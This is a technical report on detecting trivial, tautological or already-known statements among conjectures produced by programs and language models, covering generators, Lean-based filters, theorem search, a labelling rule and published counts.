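# Detecting trivial, tautological or already-known statements among machine-generated conjectures

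## Conjecture generators and the job of screening their output

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true without a proof. It stops being a conjecture when someone proves it, making it a theorem, or finds a counterexample. Euler's conjecture on sums of powers remained open for about two centuries until a counterexample disproved it.

A conjecture generator is a program or language model that outputs mathematical statements it has not itself proved or refuted. People write conjectures slowly and usually think each one worth stating, whereas generators produce thousands and leave the reader to do most of the work of picking out the worthwhile ones. This problem was already present in the late 1950s, when the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that produced large numbers of formulas of propositional logic. Davila (2024), in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*,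 names sifting that output as a central difficulty of the early systems. In this report, a screen is the sequence of checks that does the sifting by removing trivial statements and statements already on record.

### How the generators work

The longest-running family of conjecture generators compares numerical properties of stored objects, usually graphs, which are points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Siemion Fajtlowicz built the first influential one, Graffiti, in the mid-1980s. It looked for inequalities between these properties that held for every graph in its database. Davila's program, TxGraffiti, descends from Graffiti and works from a table with one row per graph and one column per property.

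Davila's paper illustrates conjecture generation with a table of nine graphs. The table lists each graph's independence number α, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and its matching number μ, the largest number of edges that share no vertex. The program picks a condition, such as that the graph is regular (every vertex has the same number of edges), and looks for the line mμ + b that is at least α in every qualifying row and has the smallest total gap. Four of the nine graphs are regular, with (μ, α) equal to (1,1), (2,2), (2,1) and (4,4). The best line is α = μ, which matches three of them exactly and is 1 too high for the fourth, so the program conjectures that "in every regular graph, α ≤ μ". Without the word "regular" the conjecture is false, because a path on three vertices has α = 2 and μ = 1. Davila calls an inequality that holds in the table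 "table-true" and keeps "theorem" for statements with a proof. TxGraffiti did make this conjecture, and mathematicians later proved it for all regular graphs that have edges.

QuickSpec belongs to a different family of generators, which enumerate expressions and test them. The program builds terms from functions the user supplies, smallest terms first, evaluates them at random values, and proposes an equation when two terms give the same value in every test. Johansson and Smallbone (2021), in *Automated Conjecturing in QuickSpec*, ran it on addition, multiplication and the greatest common divisor on the natural numbers. It returned 24 laws in about five seconds. The first was x + y = y + x, and the nineteenth was gcd(xy, xz) = x·gcd(y, z). QuickSpec has no built-in facts about arithmetic and does not prove the equations it proposes.

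A language model can generate conjectures from a prompt alone, without a table or test values. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's o3 with files from Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, and asked for new theorems "similar but not identical" to the ones there. One generated statement, from topology, is that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open. A set is semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior, that is, if its largest open part, together with the boundary points of that part, covers the whole set. The statement is true, and the proof takes a few lines. Enlarging a set never shrinks its interior or the closure of that interior, so the closure of the union's interior contains both original sets.

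A model can also be prompted with only a topic. One test case in *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) is the output of a model told to state and prove an original theorem about even numbers. A standard automatic proof command proved the theorem without help. This is only one statement, but *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training* (2020) had already described odd output from language models that filled in missing pieces of formal statements. They could supply "False" as the missing assumption, from which any conclusion follows, or complete an equation by making its two sides identical. Some of the generated statements that were most useful in later proofs were existing theorems with the variables renamed.

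Some generators now combine methods from different families. *PatternMiner* (2026) uses a language model's reasoning together with small models trained on mathematical examples, and searches the trained models for patterns worth conjecturing. It proposed and proved statements connected with a well-known list of open problems in combinatorics. After the paper was submitted, OpenAI settled one of the conjectures involved, and its result subsumed PatternMiner's. A statement can therefore go from new to known while its paper is under review.

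### False, trivial, known

A generated statement can be a poor conjecture because it is false, trivial or already known. A trivial statement is true but follows by routine steps from definitions or standard facts, though what counts as routine, and for whom, must be decided. A known statement has already been proved or refuted in print, in a formal library or in some other public record, perhaps in different words.

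One trivial conjecture from TxGraffiti is that the total domination number of a connected graph is at least two thirds of its Randić index if no vertex has more than three edges. The total domination number is the size of the smallest set of vertices such that every vertex has a neighbour in the set. The Randić index is the sum of 1/√(d(u)d(v)) over all edges uv, where d counts the edges at a vertex. Davila shows that the conjecture, which appears to link two distant quantities, follows from a simple bound on each. Let n be the number of vertices. Each vertex in the set has at most three neighbours, so the total domination number is at least n/3. The Randić index is at most n/2, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Two thirds of the index is therefore at most n/3, so the conjecture holds.

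FirstPrinciples' *Automated conjecturing*, an article from Davila's employer, says that the published TxGraffiti conjectures are not trivial restatements of known bounds. That seems fair for several of them, since their proofs needed long structural analysis. It is more debatable for the inequality α ≤ μ for regular graphs. In a graph where every vertex has r edges, any k vertices of a largest independent set have rk edges to vertices outside the set. Each outside vertex can receive at most r of those edges, so the k vertices have at least k neighbours between them. Hall's marriage theorem, a textbook result, then matches the whole set into the rest of the graph. This argument might be routine for a graph theorist, but not for a first-year student.

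A conjecture generator can produce mostly known statements. QuickSpec was run on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system whose multiplication is neither commutative nor associative. It found 14 laws, 12 of which already had standard names. Johansson and Smallbone count this as a success, reasoning that mathematicians name what interests them. But for anyone looking for new mathematics, at most two of the 14 laws could be new.

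The defects can overlap. Commutativity of addition is both trivial and known, and a conjecture refuted in print thirty years ago is both known and false. Searching for counterexamples removes only false statements, so trivial truths and textbook theorems survive every round. Stricter testing removes more false statements and leaves the trivial and known ones as a larger share of what remains. The TxGraffiti developers ran into this problem, and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) describes a separate final step that deletes known conjectures. The paper says this step needs continuing maintenance and would benefit from contributions by many mathematicians.

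Requiring a proof does not filter out trivial statements either. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced and machine-verified an identity involving the Gamma function, the golden ratio, the Riemann zeta function and e raised to iπ. Each ingredient reduces to 1, and the whole identity to 1 + 1 = 2. They also prove a theorem about why such output may be hard to avoid. It concerns an idealised generator with a perfect proof checker and access to a literature that records some share s of all valuable statements. On a worst-case family that they construct, a generator that emits only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most s/2 of the valuable ones, while one that may emit infinitely many can reach 1 − s/2. If a fifth of the valuable statements are on record, these shares are 10% and 90%. Even infinitely many trivial statements may be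 a vanishing fraction of the output, so the theorem does not estimate how much junk a real generator will produce. It does suggest that the output would still need screening even with a perfect proof checker.

### The tools

A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs step by step. The most relevant one here is Lean, which was introduced in 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its kernel, a small trusted core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the system's rules. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that acceptance shows that the exact formal statement follows, but leaves open whether the statement says what its author intended and whether it is new or significant.

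Mathlib, the source of the o3 prompts above, is the main community library of definitions and theorems for Lean. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions in an undated count. The library is large but covers only a small part of published mathematics.

Users rarely write Lean proofs out in full. Instead they call tactics, which *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) describes as programs that write proofs. Some tactics do one small step and others attempt the whole goal. In Porto's trials, the tactic decide proved 2 + 2 = 4, norm_num proved n + 0 = n, and aesop, which searches more widely, proved that the sum of four even numbers is even. If a tactic of this sort succeeds unaided, the statement is a strong candidate for "trivial". Another command, exact?, searches the library for a theorem that settles the goal, so it can test whether a statement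 is already known. Failure of both shows little because, as Onda and colleagues point out, the statement may need a cleverer proof or may be false.

Tactics work only on statements written in Lean, so a statement in ordinary mathematical language must first be formalised, or translated into Lean. Language models now do much of this translation, and the compiler doesn't catch all their errors. For example, one of Porto's translations compiled even though it had changed an "if and only if" to an "if".

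A conjecture that is missing from the library may still appear in the literature. Ordinary search engines return whole papers, and the relevant result may be a lemma on page 30 that the abstract doesn't mention. Theorem retrieval returns individual theorems instead. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoremSearch, a search engine of this kind. A language model writes a short plain-English description of each theorem, and a second model turns the description into a text embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. The engine embeds each query with the same model and returns the theorems whose embeddings are nearest. This method handles changes in wording far better than keyword matching, but it works less well on a theorem such as "every such ring has the property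 above", which depends on earlier text for its meaning. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a search engine that first adds to each statement the definitions and earlier results it depends on.

Retrieval finds statements similar to a conjecture, and a model judge increasingly decides whether any of them is the same theorem. A model judge is a language model asked to rate or classify a statement. In AViD, Porto's pipeline for checking whether results are new, the judge compares the statement with each retrieved candidate and labels the candidate equivalent, a generalisation, a specialisation or different. Other projects ask a judge whether a statement is trivial, or whether it is interesting, which is a much vaguer question.

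### The order of the steps

Full screening starts inside the generator, which can filter out statements that its earlier output already covers. The remaining statements are tested for counterexamples to remove false ones, then formalised and run through automatic proof tactics. Those the tactics cannot prove go to a search of Mathlib, then to theorem retrieval over the published literature, and a model judge compares each statement with the retrieved candidates. A person reads the doubtful cases and any statements still left. Finally, someone estimates how much the whole sequence missed. AViD follows the middle part of this order, from tactics to library to literature, and stops as soon as one step succeeds, because tactics run locally with little compute while a literature search needs several outside services and a judge.

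### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a screen works. Precision is the share of removed statements that are trivial or already known, and recall is the share of trivial or known statements that the screen removes. Suppose a generator returns 100 true statements, of which 40 are trivial or known, and the screen removes 30. If 24 of those 30 are trivial or known, precision is 24/30, or 80%, and recall is 24/40, or 60%. Removing all 100 statements would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 40%, so neither figure is very informative alone.

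A related measure for retrieval is Hit@k, the share of queries for which the right theorem appears among the first k search results. If the original of a known statement is not among them, the judge will normally miss the match too. The contents of the search index also set a recall ceiling. If the index holds half of the known results, no search of it can find more than half.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because the removed statements can be inspected, whereas recall requires knowing what slipped through. Neither measures how clean the surviving list is, because that also depends on the generator. In the example, 70 statements survive and 16 of them, about 23%, are trivial or known. If a worse generator produces 80 bad statements in 100, and the same screen catches bad statements and loses good ones at the same rates as before, it removes 48 bad statements and 2 good ones.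 Precision rises to 96% and recall stays at 60%, but 32 of the 50 survivors, or 64%, are trivial or known.

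## Deciding what counts as trivial, tautological or already known

Reviewers who screen the same list of conjectures will label many of them differently unless they agree beforehand on what the labels mean. Part of the trouble is that people use "trivial" for several different defects, which call for different checks. A truth table can expose a statement that is true by logical form, but nobody can tell from a statement alone that someone proved it in 1928. These are the categories a screener needs:

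| Category | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology by logical form | A number is prime if and only if it is not the case that it is not prime. | "Not not p" is equivalent to p, whatever p means. |
| True by unfolding a definition | A group is abelian if and only if xy = yx for all its elements x and y. | This is the definition of "abelian". |
| Vacuous | Every odd perfect number below 100 is divisible by 7. | A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors. The only ones below 100 are 6 and 28. |
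| Routine corollary | The sum of four even numbers is even. | Apply the same fact about two even numbers three times. |
| Special case of a known theorem | No positive integers satisfy x⁷ + y⁷ = z⁷. | This is Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 7. |
| Equivalent restatement | For every n there is a prime larger than n. | Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. |
| Settled in the literature | No fifth power is a sum of four positive fifth powers. | Lander and Parkin refuted this in 1966: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. |

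Sometimes nobody knows whether a statement is vacuous. Euler proved that every odd perfect number is a prime power times a square, and whether any odd perfect numbers exist is still an open question. His theorem may be vacuous, but it would be absurd to delete it on that suspicion. Labelling a statement vacuous therefore requires a proof that nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

### The decorated identity

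The identity that Li and colleagues generated with a short script looks much deeper than it is. In full, it is:

Γ(1/2)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

Take the pieces in order:

- The Gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers, and Γ(1/2) = √π. Its square divided by π is 1.
- Euler's formula gives e^(iπ) = −1, so e^(iπ) + 2 = 1.
- The golden ratio φ is the positive solution of x² = x + 1, so φ² − φ = 1.
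- The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ where that sum converges, and a standard extension gives it the value −1/2 at s = 0. Hence −2ζ(0) = 1.
- The series on the right adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, and exp undoes the logarithm, leaving 2.

The left side is 1 + 1·1·1, so the whole identity is 1 + 1 = 2.

The identity isn't a tautology, because although the fact about φ comes straight from a definition, Γ(1/2) requires an integral, and ζ(0) requires complex analysis since the original sum diverges there. All five facts are in textbooks, so anyone who has taken the right courses would see the identity as a routine corollary, though it would baffle other readers. Probably nobody had written it down before, so a screen that checked only for earlier publications would have let it through. Replacing any 1 in it with another expression equal to 1 gives a new identity of the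 same kind.

Li and colleagues define a trivial statement as one that is valid but worthless. This definition suits their theorem on unavoidable trivia, which takes the set of valuable statements as given, but it is hard for a reviewer to apply. For example, they class 2592 = 2⁵·9² as worthless, but someone who likes number puzzles might well value it because, as the puzzle writer Henry Dudeney noticed, both sides use the same digits in the same order. Reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a statement follows easily from standard facts than on whether it is worthless.

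### Why logical equivalence fails as a test

Defining a restatement as any statement logically equivalent to a known result would make every theorem a restatement. Two statements A and B are equivalent over some axioms if the axioms prove that each implies the other. If the axioms prove both A and B, they also prove "A implies B", since an implication with a true conclusion holds whatever its hypothesis, and "B implies A" for the same reason. Over the usual axioms of arithmetic, Euclid's theorem on primes is therefore equivalent to the irrationality of √2, and both are equivalent to 0 = 0.

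Calling every logical truth trivial would also make hard theorems trivial once their axioms are stated as hypotheses. If a theorem T follows from a finite list of axioms, then "if these axioms hold, T holds" is true by logic alone. Mizrahi's *What isn’t obvious about ‘obvious’*, which set out to check such ideas against the writing of logicians, quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that "every logical truth is obvious". Quine counted a truth as obvious if a chain of individually obvious steps leads to it. By that standard, even theorems that took centuries to prove are obvious when stated in this form.

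B restates A if a short argument derives B from A, another derives A from B, and each uses the statement it starts from. For example, "for every n there is a prime larger than n" restates Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, because only finitely many numbers are at most n. The irrationality of √2 does not restate Euclid's theorem, because deriving the theorem from that fact would mean proving it from scratch without using the fact at all. For B to be a special case of A, only the short argument from A to B is needed.

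However, easy equivalence is not transitive, because a hundred one-line rewrites can connect two statements that no reader would recognise as the same. A reviewer should therefore compare a conjecture directly with the known result, rather than through a series of intermediate versions.

### Measuring the cost

The length of a statement's shortest proof seems a natural measure of triviality, but finding that proof is usually infeasible. A known proof gives only an upper limit, which depends on what one counts. In *Proof Perplexity*, Das and Banerjee (2026) examined a formalised proof by Anthropic's language model Claude about the zeros of the zeta function. They put the size of one lemma's fully expanded proof at 64,703,611, yet an automated prover proved the lemma with 15 tactic applications.

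Proof length is also a poor measure of difficulty. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a routine computation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. Gangloff tested whether the ratio of proof length to statement length picks out the theorems that Mathlib's contributors list as the main results of a file. Within a field, the ratio ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one in 68.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A combination of features available when the theorem was proved reached 78.3%. Main results aren't quite the same as non-trivial ones, but the test suggests that proof length carries some information and shouldn't be the only criterion.

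Another approach is to call a statement trivial if an agreed set of tactics proves it within an agreed time. Anyone with the same software can repeat this test. Onda and colleagues use the tactic aesop, and describe the statements it fails to prove as only "potentially non-trivial". *MathlibLemma* (2026), a project to generate lemmas missing from Mathlib, uses the same tactic as a "lightweight proxy" for triviality. An older example of the idea is Mizar, a proof assistant that dates from the 1970s. Its checker is deliberately weak, so users must break harder inferences into steps that it accepts. According to *Mizar Proof Structure*, from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem provers, the designers were trying to capture obviousness by making the accepted steps neither too strong nor too simple for a human reader.

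People and provers find different things easy. John McCarthy distinguished what is mathematically obvious from what is logically obvious. After years in a field, a mathematician may immediately see a step that standard proof search would struggle with. The tactics in Porto's trials failed to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², because the proof needs induction, which they don't attempt. Yet a school pupil can see the result by drawing a growing square of dots. The tactics also failed on "n is even if and only if 2 divides n". Porto counts both as correctly classified non-trivial statements, which is generous, since people find both easy. The outcome can also vary for a single theorem. The tactic aesop proved the statement about four even numbers, but ran more than ten times over its time limit on an earlier, more complicated translation of it. Porto therefore ties the result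 to the combination of formal statement, tactic and time limit, not to the theorem.

Counting a statement as trivial when a specialist immediately sees that it is true is closer to what most users of a conjecture generator care about. But specialists remember different things, and almost any result looks obvious to someone who has already seen the proof. Asking the specialist to write down the derivation in a few minutes helps a great deal, because another person can then check it.

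For a long list of conjectures, it makes sense to filter automatically first, then test each remaining statement by trying to write out a derivation. Some researchers instead compute a score from features of the statement, as in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), but someone still has to justify the cut-off.

### Trivial for whom, and when

In 1772 Euler reported that 2³¹ − 1 is prime, after long hand calculations. A laptop can now confirm this in a fraction of a second. The irrationality of √2 has also become easy to prove automatically. In the version of Mathlib that Porto used, the tactic norm_num proves it directly with a shortcut, so Porto had to bar the tactic from statements about irrational numbers to keep the pipeline from counting this classical theorem as trivial.

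The contents of the library matter just as much. Das and Banerjee measured how hard it was for an automated prover to recover each step of Claude's proof from Mathlib and the preceding steps. One step was von Neumann's 1937 trace inequality, which bounds the trace of a product of two matrices in terms of their singular values. Mathlib did not contain the inequality until this project formalised it. The prover failed to recover it, and it received the highest possible surprise score. Das and Banerjee note that a high score shows that a step could not be recovered from Mathlib, not that the idea is new. They also describe PriorProof, a measure by N. Somani that compares a proof with Mathlib as it stood before the quarter in which the theorem appeared. Under that measure, a proof method can be novel when it first appears and become ordinary as later proofs adopt it.

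A statement is therefore trivial relative to a reader, a library and a date, and a label that omits them is incomplete.

A statement is already known if someone has proved it, regardless of who is reading. One source is enough to show that it is known, but a failed search doesn't show that it is new, because the result may be in a book that nobody indexed. Porto took twelve earlier works that withdrawn papers had duplicated and looked them up by name in two large theorem indexes. Neither index contained any of them.

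Only an earlier source can show that a result was already known. Porto's pipeline labelled a 2012 result as known because of a 2018 paper until Porto added a date check. An unsuccessful search can support at most "no match found", with a list of what the reviewer searched.

### Easy but useful, known but forgotten

Some statements are easy to prove and still worth having. Claude's proof about the zeta function contains an inequality that limits how many large eigenvalues a certain kind of matrix can have. Das and Banerjee's prover recovered it with little effort, measured at 13 against an original proof size of 150. Yet they report that Anthropic's technical report singles out this inequality as the new analytic idea in the argument. The prover could use earlier steps of the same proof, so the inequality was not necessarily easy to prove from Mathlib alone. Even so, the hard part was thinking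 of the statement, and a screen that used this prover and these background facts might have deleted the most valuable line in the paper.

*MathlibLemma* targets folklore lemmas, which are facts that specialists use but nobody has added to the Mathlib library. Adding them can save work for people who write formal proofs, even though specialists already know them. Gangloff gives two related examples: a reformulation that adds no new fact but can shorten many proofs, and a dull generalisation that is new but follows by a routine adaptation of an existing proof. Someone building a library would want the reformulation, but someone looking for publishable theorems would probably want neither.

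This is a good reason to separate labelling from deletion, as Onda and colleagues do. They keep the conjectures that aesop can prove because these are still useful for training a prover.

Reviewers should still label a forgotten result "known". One of the withdrawn papers in Porto's test set dates from 2016 and contains a result that Hardy and Littlewood had proved around 1928. The result was already known, even if the 2016 author had no idea of it. Gangloff notes that people can miss a result they would have found interesting because it is in a little-read paper or is a lemma inside a long proof. Rediscovering such a result may be useful, particularly if the new proof is clearer, and a reviewer can add that the result deserves more attention.

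### What older work on interestingness adds

*On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) surveyed five programs that made conjectures, from Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) to Colton's own HR. It found that the programs rated ideas by six criteria: plausibility on the available data, novelty, surprise, applicability, comprehensibility and usefulness for a task set by the user.

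In these programs, a statement counted as novel if the program had not already produced it. AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was new to AM but had been known for more than two centuries. HR also checked for needless hypotheses. Given "if P and R, then Q", it tried to prove "if P, then Q" and "if R, then Q", and kept the stronger statement if it succeeded. This check catches a defect that the categories above would miss, such as the unnecessary condition "larger than 10" in "if n is even and larger than 10, then n² is even".

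Colton and colleagues report John Conway's view that a good conjecture "should be outrageous". HR estimated how surprising an equivalence was by counting the concepts used to build one side but not the other. This would expose a statement whose sides are nearly the same, but a similar count would presumably rate the decorated identity as very surprising, because its two sides look so different. A program can add concepts at will, so an unlikely combination of them is weak evidence of depth.

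Applicability, the share of stored objects that satisfy a conjecture's hypotheses, is the most useful of the six for a screener. If the share is zero, the conjecture may be vacuous. If it is tiny, the conjecture may apply to almost nothing, like the claim that every group satisfying xy = x for all x and y is abelian, which covers only the group with one element. Colton and colleagues advise discarding conjectures whose hypotheses only trivial objects satisfy, unless the user wants something highly specialised. They also warn that the same measurement can support opposite conclusions. One program might rate the concept "even prime" low because it has a single example, while another might rate it high because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime.

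Their survey does not show that any of these measures matches human judgement, a question they expressly left out of scope. They also concede that early ratings can be badly wrong, noting that Fermat's Last Theorem might have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had been easy to prove. A screener would do best to record interest separately from triviality, because reviewers can check a derivation more easily than a prediction about what will matter.

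### A labelling rule

Before they start, the reviewers write down the reader they have in mind (for example, a second-year graduate student in the field), the library version, the tactics with their time limits, and a cut-off date. The cut-off is normally the day the generator produced the statement. Each reviewer applies all four steps to every statement, because more than one label may apply.

1. **Vacuous:** the reviewer can prove that nothing satisfies the hypotheses. If only trivial objects satisfy them, the reviewer adds a note.
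2. **Known:** the reviewer can cite a source from before the cut-off date that proves or refutes the statement. The source may instead prove a different result, provided that a derivation of at most ten lines uses that result to settle the statement. The reviewer then adds "special case" or "restatement".
3. **Trivial:** the agreed tactics prove the statement, or the reviewer can derive it in at most ten lines from definitions and facts that the chosen reader knows. If the derivation uses only logic and definitions, the reviewer adds "tautology".
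4. **No match found:** none of the other labels applies. The reviewer lists the indexes searched and the date, and does not write "new".

Ten lines is an arbitrary limit, but both reviewers must use the same one. If they disagree about a label, they keep it when the reviewer who proposed it can produce a source, derivation or tactic run that the other can check.

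## How much generated output is trivial or known

To count trivial and known statements in a generator's output, researchers have mostly run one or two automatic filters, which are cruder than the rule above, and reported what is left. The share removed ranges from nothing to about two thirds, and much of that variation comes from the choice of prompt and filter.

### Two filters in Lean

The largest count for a language model is from June 2025. Onda and colleagues gave 40 Mathlib files to o3 and told it to write as many new theorems as possible, with "slight variations" on the existing ones. Statements that passed the library check became the input for the next round, for up to 15 rounds per file. The counts were:

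- o3 wrote 12,289 statements.
- Lean could parse 10,950 of them (89%).
- The command exact? found no match for 4,130. It removed the other 6,820, or 62% of the valid statements.
- The tactic aesop failed to prove 3,776. It removed the other 354, or 9% of those that exact? had left.

The 62% includes repeats as well as theorems already in Mathlib, because the command could also use statements that o3 had written earlier and nobody had proved. It therefore removed repeats of false statements too. Onda and colleagues do not separate the two groups. One of their files, on commutators in group theory, contains a single theorem, from which o3 wrote 412 statements. Of these, 392 were valid and 108 passed both filters. Repetition presumably caused much of the 72% loss among valid statements.

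The 9% figure leaves out the 6,820 statements that exact? had already removed, many of which aesop would probably have proved, so it is not the share of trivial statements. The counts show only that aesop could prove between 354 (3%) and 7,174 (66%) of the 10,950 valid statements.

Some of the 3,776 survivors may be false. In a related test on 192 topology conjectures, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, tried 128 times to prove each one. It proved 47, and 50 after further training. The other 142 are false or too hard for that prover.

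Even the proved statements include some that any topologist would call trivial. Onda and colleagues print a theorem that the empty set is pre-open, where a set is pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure. Another of their theorems is that if A is semi-open, then the interior of A lies inside the interior of A's closure. This holds for every set A, because A always lies inside its closure, so the semi-open condition is unnecessary. Porto reuses exact? and aesop in AViD, so it misses the same kinds of trivial statement.

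### New to Mathlib, in print since 1965

Surviving conjectures may also be known outside Mathlib. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025), by much the same research group, tested this with three kinds of set that topologists have studied but Mathlib does not define: semi-open, pre-open and alpha-open. A set is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The researchers called the three properties P1, P2 and P3 to stop o3 from drawing on its training data. The model then alternated between writing conjectures and proving them.

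Over 20 runs it proved 2,123 theorems, about 106 per run. In five of the runs it proved that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. Olav Njåstad had published this in 1965 as part of a proof that the alpha-open sets form a topology. The exact? filter did not remove the theorem because neither Mathlib nor the run's earlier output contained it. Njåstad's result also covers a theorem from the June 2025 study, that the union of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open, since every topology is closed under unions.

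Given only the definitions, o3 failed to prove the intersection theorem in 80 attempts, so a strong prover can fail to prove a statement that has been known for sixty years.

Kasaura and colleagues do not report how many conjectures `exact?` removed, so their study gives no rate of known statements. They do report that o3 could prove 1,935 of the 2,123 theorems (91%) again from the definitions alone. This figure overstates the share of easy statements among all the conjectures, because the 2,123 include only those that o3 had already proved once, which excluded most of the hard ones.

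### A small literature, checked by hand

In *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo (2024) compared generated conjectures directly with the literature. They chose solubilizers, a subject in group theory with very little literature. The solubilizer of an element x of a finite group is the set of all y in the group such that x and y together generate a soluble group, which is one that can be built up in steps from commutative groups. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote conjectures about solubilizers, then wrote code to search for counterexamples.

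The three models produced 757 conjectures, of which 420 (55.48%) were distinct. The code never ran for 271 of these, found a counterexample for 109, and found none for 40. The total of 792 given in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* looks like a mistake, because the original counts for the three models add up to 757, and only that total fits the 55.48% in both papers.

An author of one of the seven earlier papers on solubilizers checked all 420 conjectures and found one match, a theorem already in the prompt. The check seems to have missed special cases, so the true rate is probably higher than 1 in 420. GPT-4o wrote several separate conjectures that a solubilizer in a non-soluble group cannot exceed, or cannot equal, a particular size. As claims about exact size, those for 2, 3, 9, 11, 25 and 49 follow directly from a theorem that Chuharski and colleagues cite in their appendix, which rules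 out every prime and every square of a prime.

They print six conjectures for which the code found no counterexample, two of them from a small extra trial with OpenAI's o1. Every one turns out to be trivial, known or false:

- **True by definition.** If G is not soluble and y is in the solubilizer of x, then x and y do not generate G. By definition they generate a soluble group.
- **Vacuous.** One conjecture assumes that x and its conjugate by y never generate a soluble group, whatever y is. If y is the identity, the conjugate is x itself, and a single element always generates a soluble group.
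- **Special case of a known theorem.** In a non-soluble group, no solubilizer is a cyclic group. Doron Hai-Reuven had proved in 2013 that if all the elements of one solubilizer commute with each other, the whole group is commutative.
- **Routine corollary of a known theorem.** The elements common to the solubilizers of all x outside the soluble radical (the largest soluble normal subgroup) are exactly the radical. This takes two lines from a theorem of Guralnick and colleagues, that an element is in the radical if and only if it generates a soluble group with every other element.
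- **False.** If two solubilizers overlap, they share a non-trivial normal subgroup of G. This fails in A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. Its only non-trivial normal subgroup is A5 itself, and no element except the identity has all of A5 as its solubilizer.
- **False, with a printed proof.** If a solubilizer in a non-soluble group is a subgroup, its Frattini subgroup (the intersection of its maximal subgroups) lies in that of G. In PSL(2,8), a simple group with 504 elements, the solubilizer of an element of order 9 is the symmetry group of a regular nine-sided polygon. Its Frattini subgroup has three elements, while that of PSL(2,8) has one.

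The proof of the last conjecture shows that each maximal subgroup of the solubilizer lies in some maximal subgroup of G, but the conclusion needs all the maximal subgroups of G. The prompt suggested testing every simple group with up to a million elements. Both counterexamples are in that range, so the models' test code must have been wrong or incomplete. Six printed examples are too few to estimate a rate for the other survivors, but they suggest that 40 is probably too high a count of plausible new conjectures.

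### Remembered lemmas

A model can also produce known statements because they were in its training data. Johansson and Smallbone (2023), in *Exploring Mathematical Conjecturing with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for lemmas in the proof assistant Isabelle. For a sorting program, GPT-4 returned seven lemmas, all true. One, that a list with one element is sorted, repeated a line of the definition in the prompt.

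They then tried a little-known library of functions for combining and rotating drawings. In the two runs they print, 7 of 14 lemmas and 6 of 8 are marked correct. One of these, that two 45-degree turns make a quarter turn, is false for the code they used, which had a bug. Isabelle's simp tactic could prove all the true lemmas, so all of them are trivial if that means provable by simp, although several would be useful to someone working with the library.

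The most extreme result came from a file on forcing, a technique in set theory, for which GPT-4 returned only lemmas already in the file, usually with their original names. For a file on probability, it produced standard results such as Bayes' theorem. Johansson and Smallbone found signs that GPT-4 had trained on Isabelle's public libraries and on the output of their own conjecture generators, so they could not tell whether it was recalling lemmas or inventing them. When they replaced the names of the drawing functions with unrelated words, the lemmas specific to drawing disappeared and only generic ones, such as associativity, remained.

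The study gives no overall rate of known lemmas. It cites a finding that between 10% and 30% of conjectures from the earlier skip-tree model, which filled in missing pieces of formal statements, were both true and new. The rest were false or were instances of theorems in the model's training data.

### Counts from 2026

The 2026 studies use newer generators, but their counts are no easier to interpret. In *AutoGraphForge*, Pastorek (2026) ran Graffiti3, a successor to TxGraffiti, and tested its conjectures against about 348,000 graphs. A filter compared each conjecture with 559 known relations between graph properties and could also recognise some consequences of combining them. The filter flagged about 33 conjectures as known, and 6,522 others survived.

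Pastorek then looked at the 100 survivors that hold with equality on the most graphs. Many were trivial. One type had the form "if a graph's radius is at most k, the graph is connected", but the radius is only defined for connected graphs. An automatic classification of the same 100 found 49 known results, 2 that followed from stronger survivors and 1 with an unnecessary condition. It labelled the other 48 "promising".

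The 49 are hard to square with the 33 flagged in the whole run. Perhaps the filter had grown in the meantime, but Pastorek does not explain the difference. The top 100 are also a poor guide to the other survivors, since classical bounds are often the ones that hold with equality most often. And "promising" means only that no automatic check caught the conjecture. The one ranked 91st concerns bipartite graphs, whose vertices split into two groups with edges only between the groups. It states that the edge-cover number, the fewest edges that together touch every vertex, is at most the annihilation number, which is computed from the list of vertex degrees. Pastorek's proof is short:

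1. By a theorem of Gallai, the edge-cover number is n − μ, where n is the number of vertices and μ the matching number.
2. In a bipartite graph, Kőnig's theorem makes n − μ equal to the independence number α.
3. Ryan Pepper had already proved that α is at most the annihilation number.

A reviewer using the ten-line limit would label this conjecture trivial if the chosen reader knows those three theorems. Otherwise, the reviewer would label it known, because it follows from Pepper's bound.

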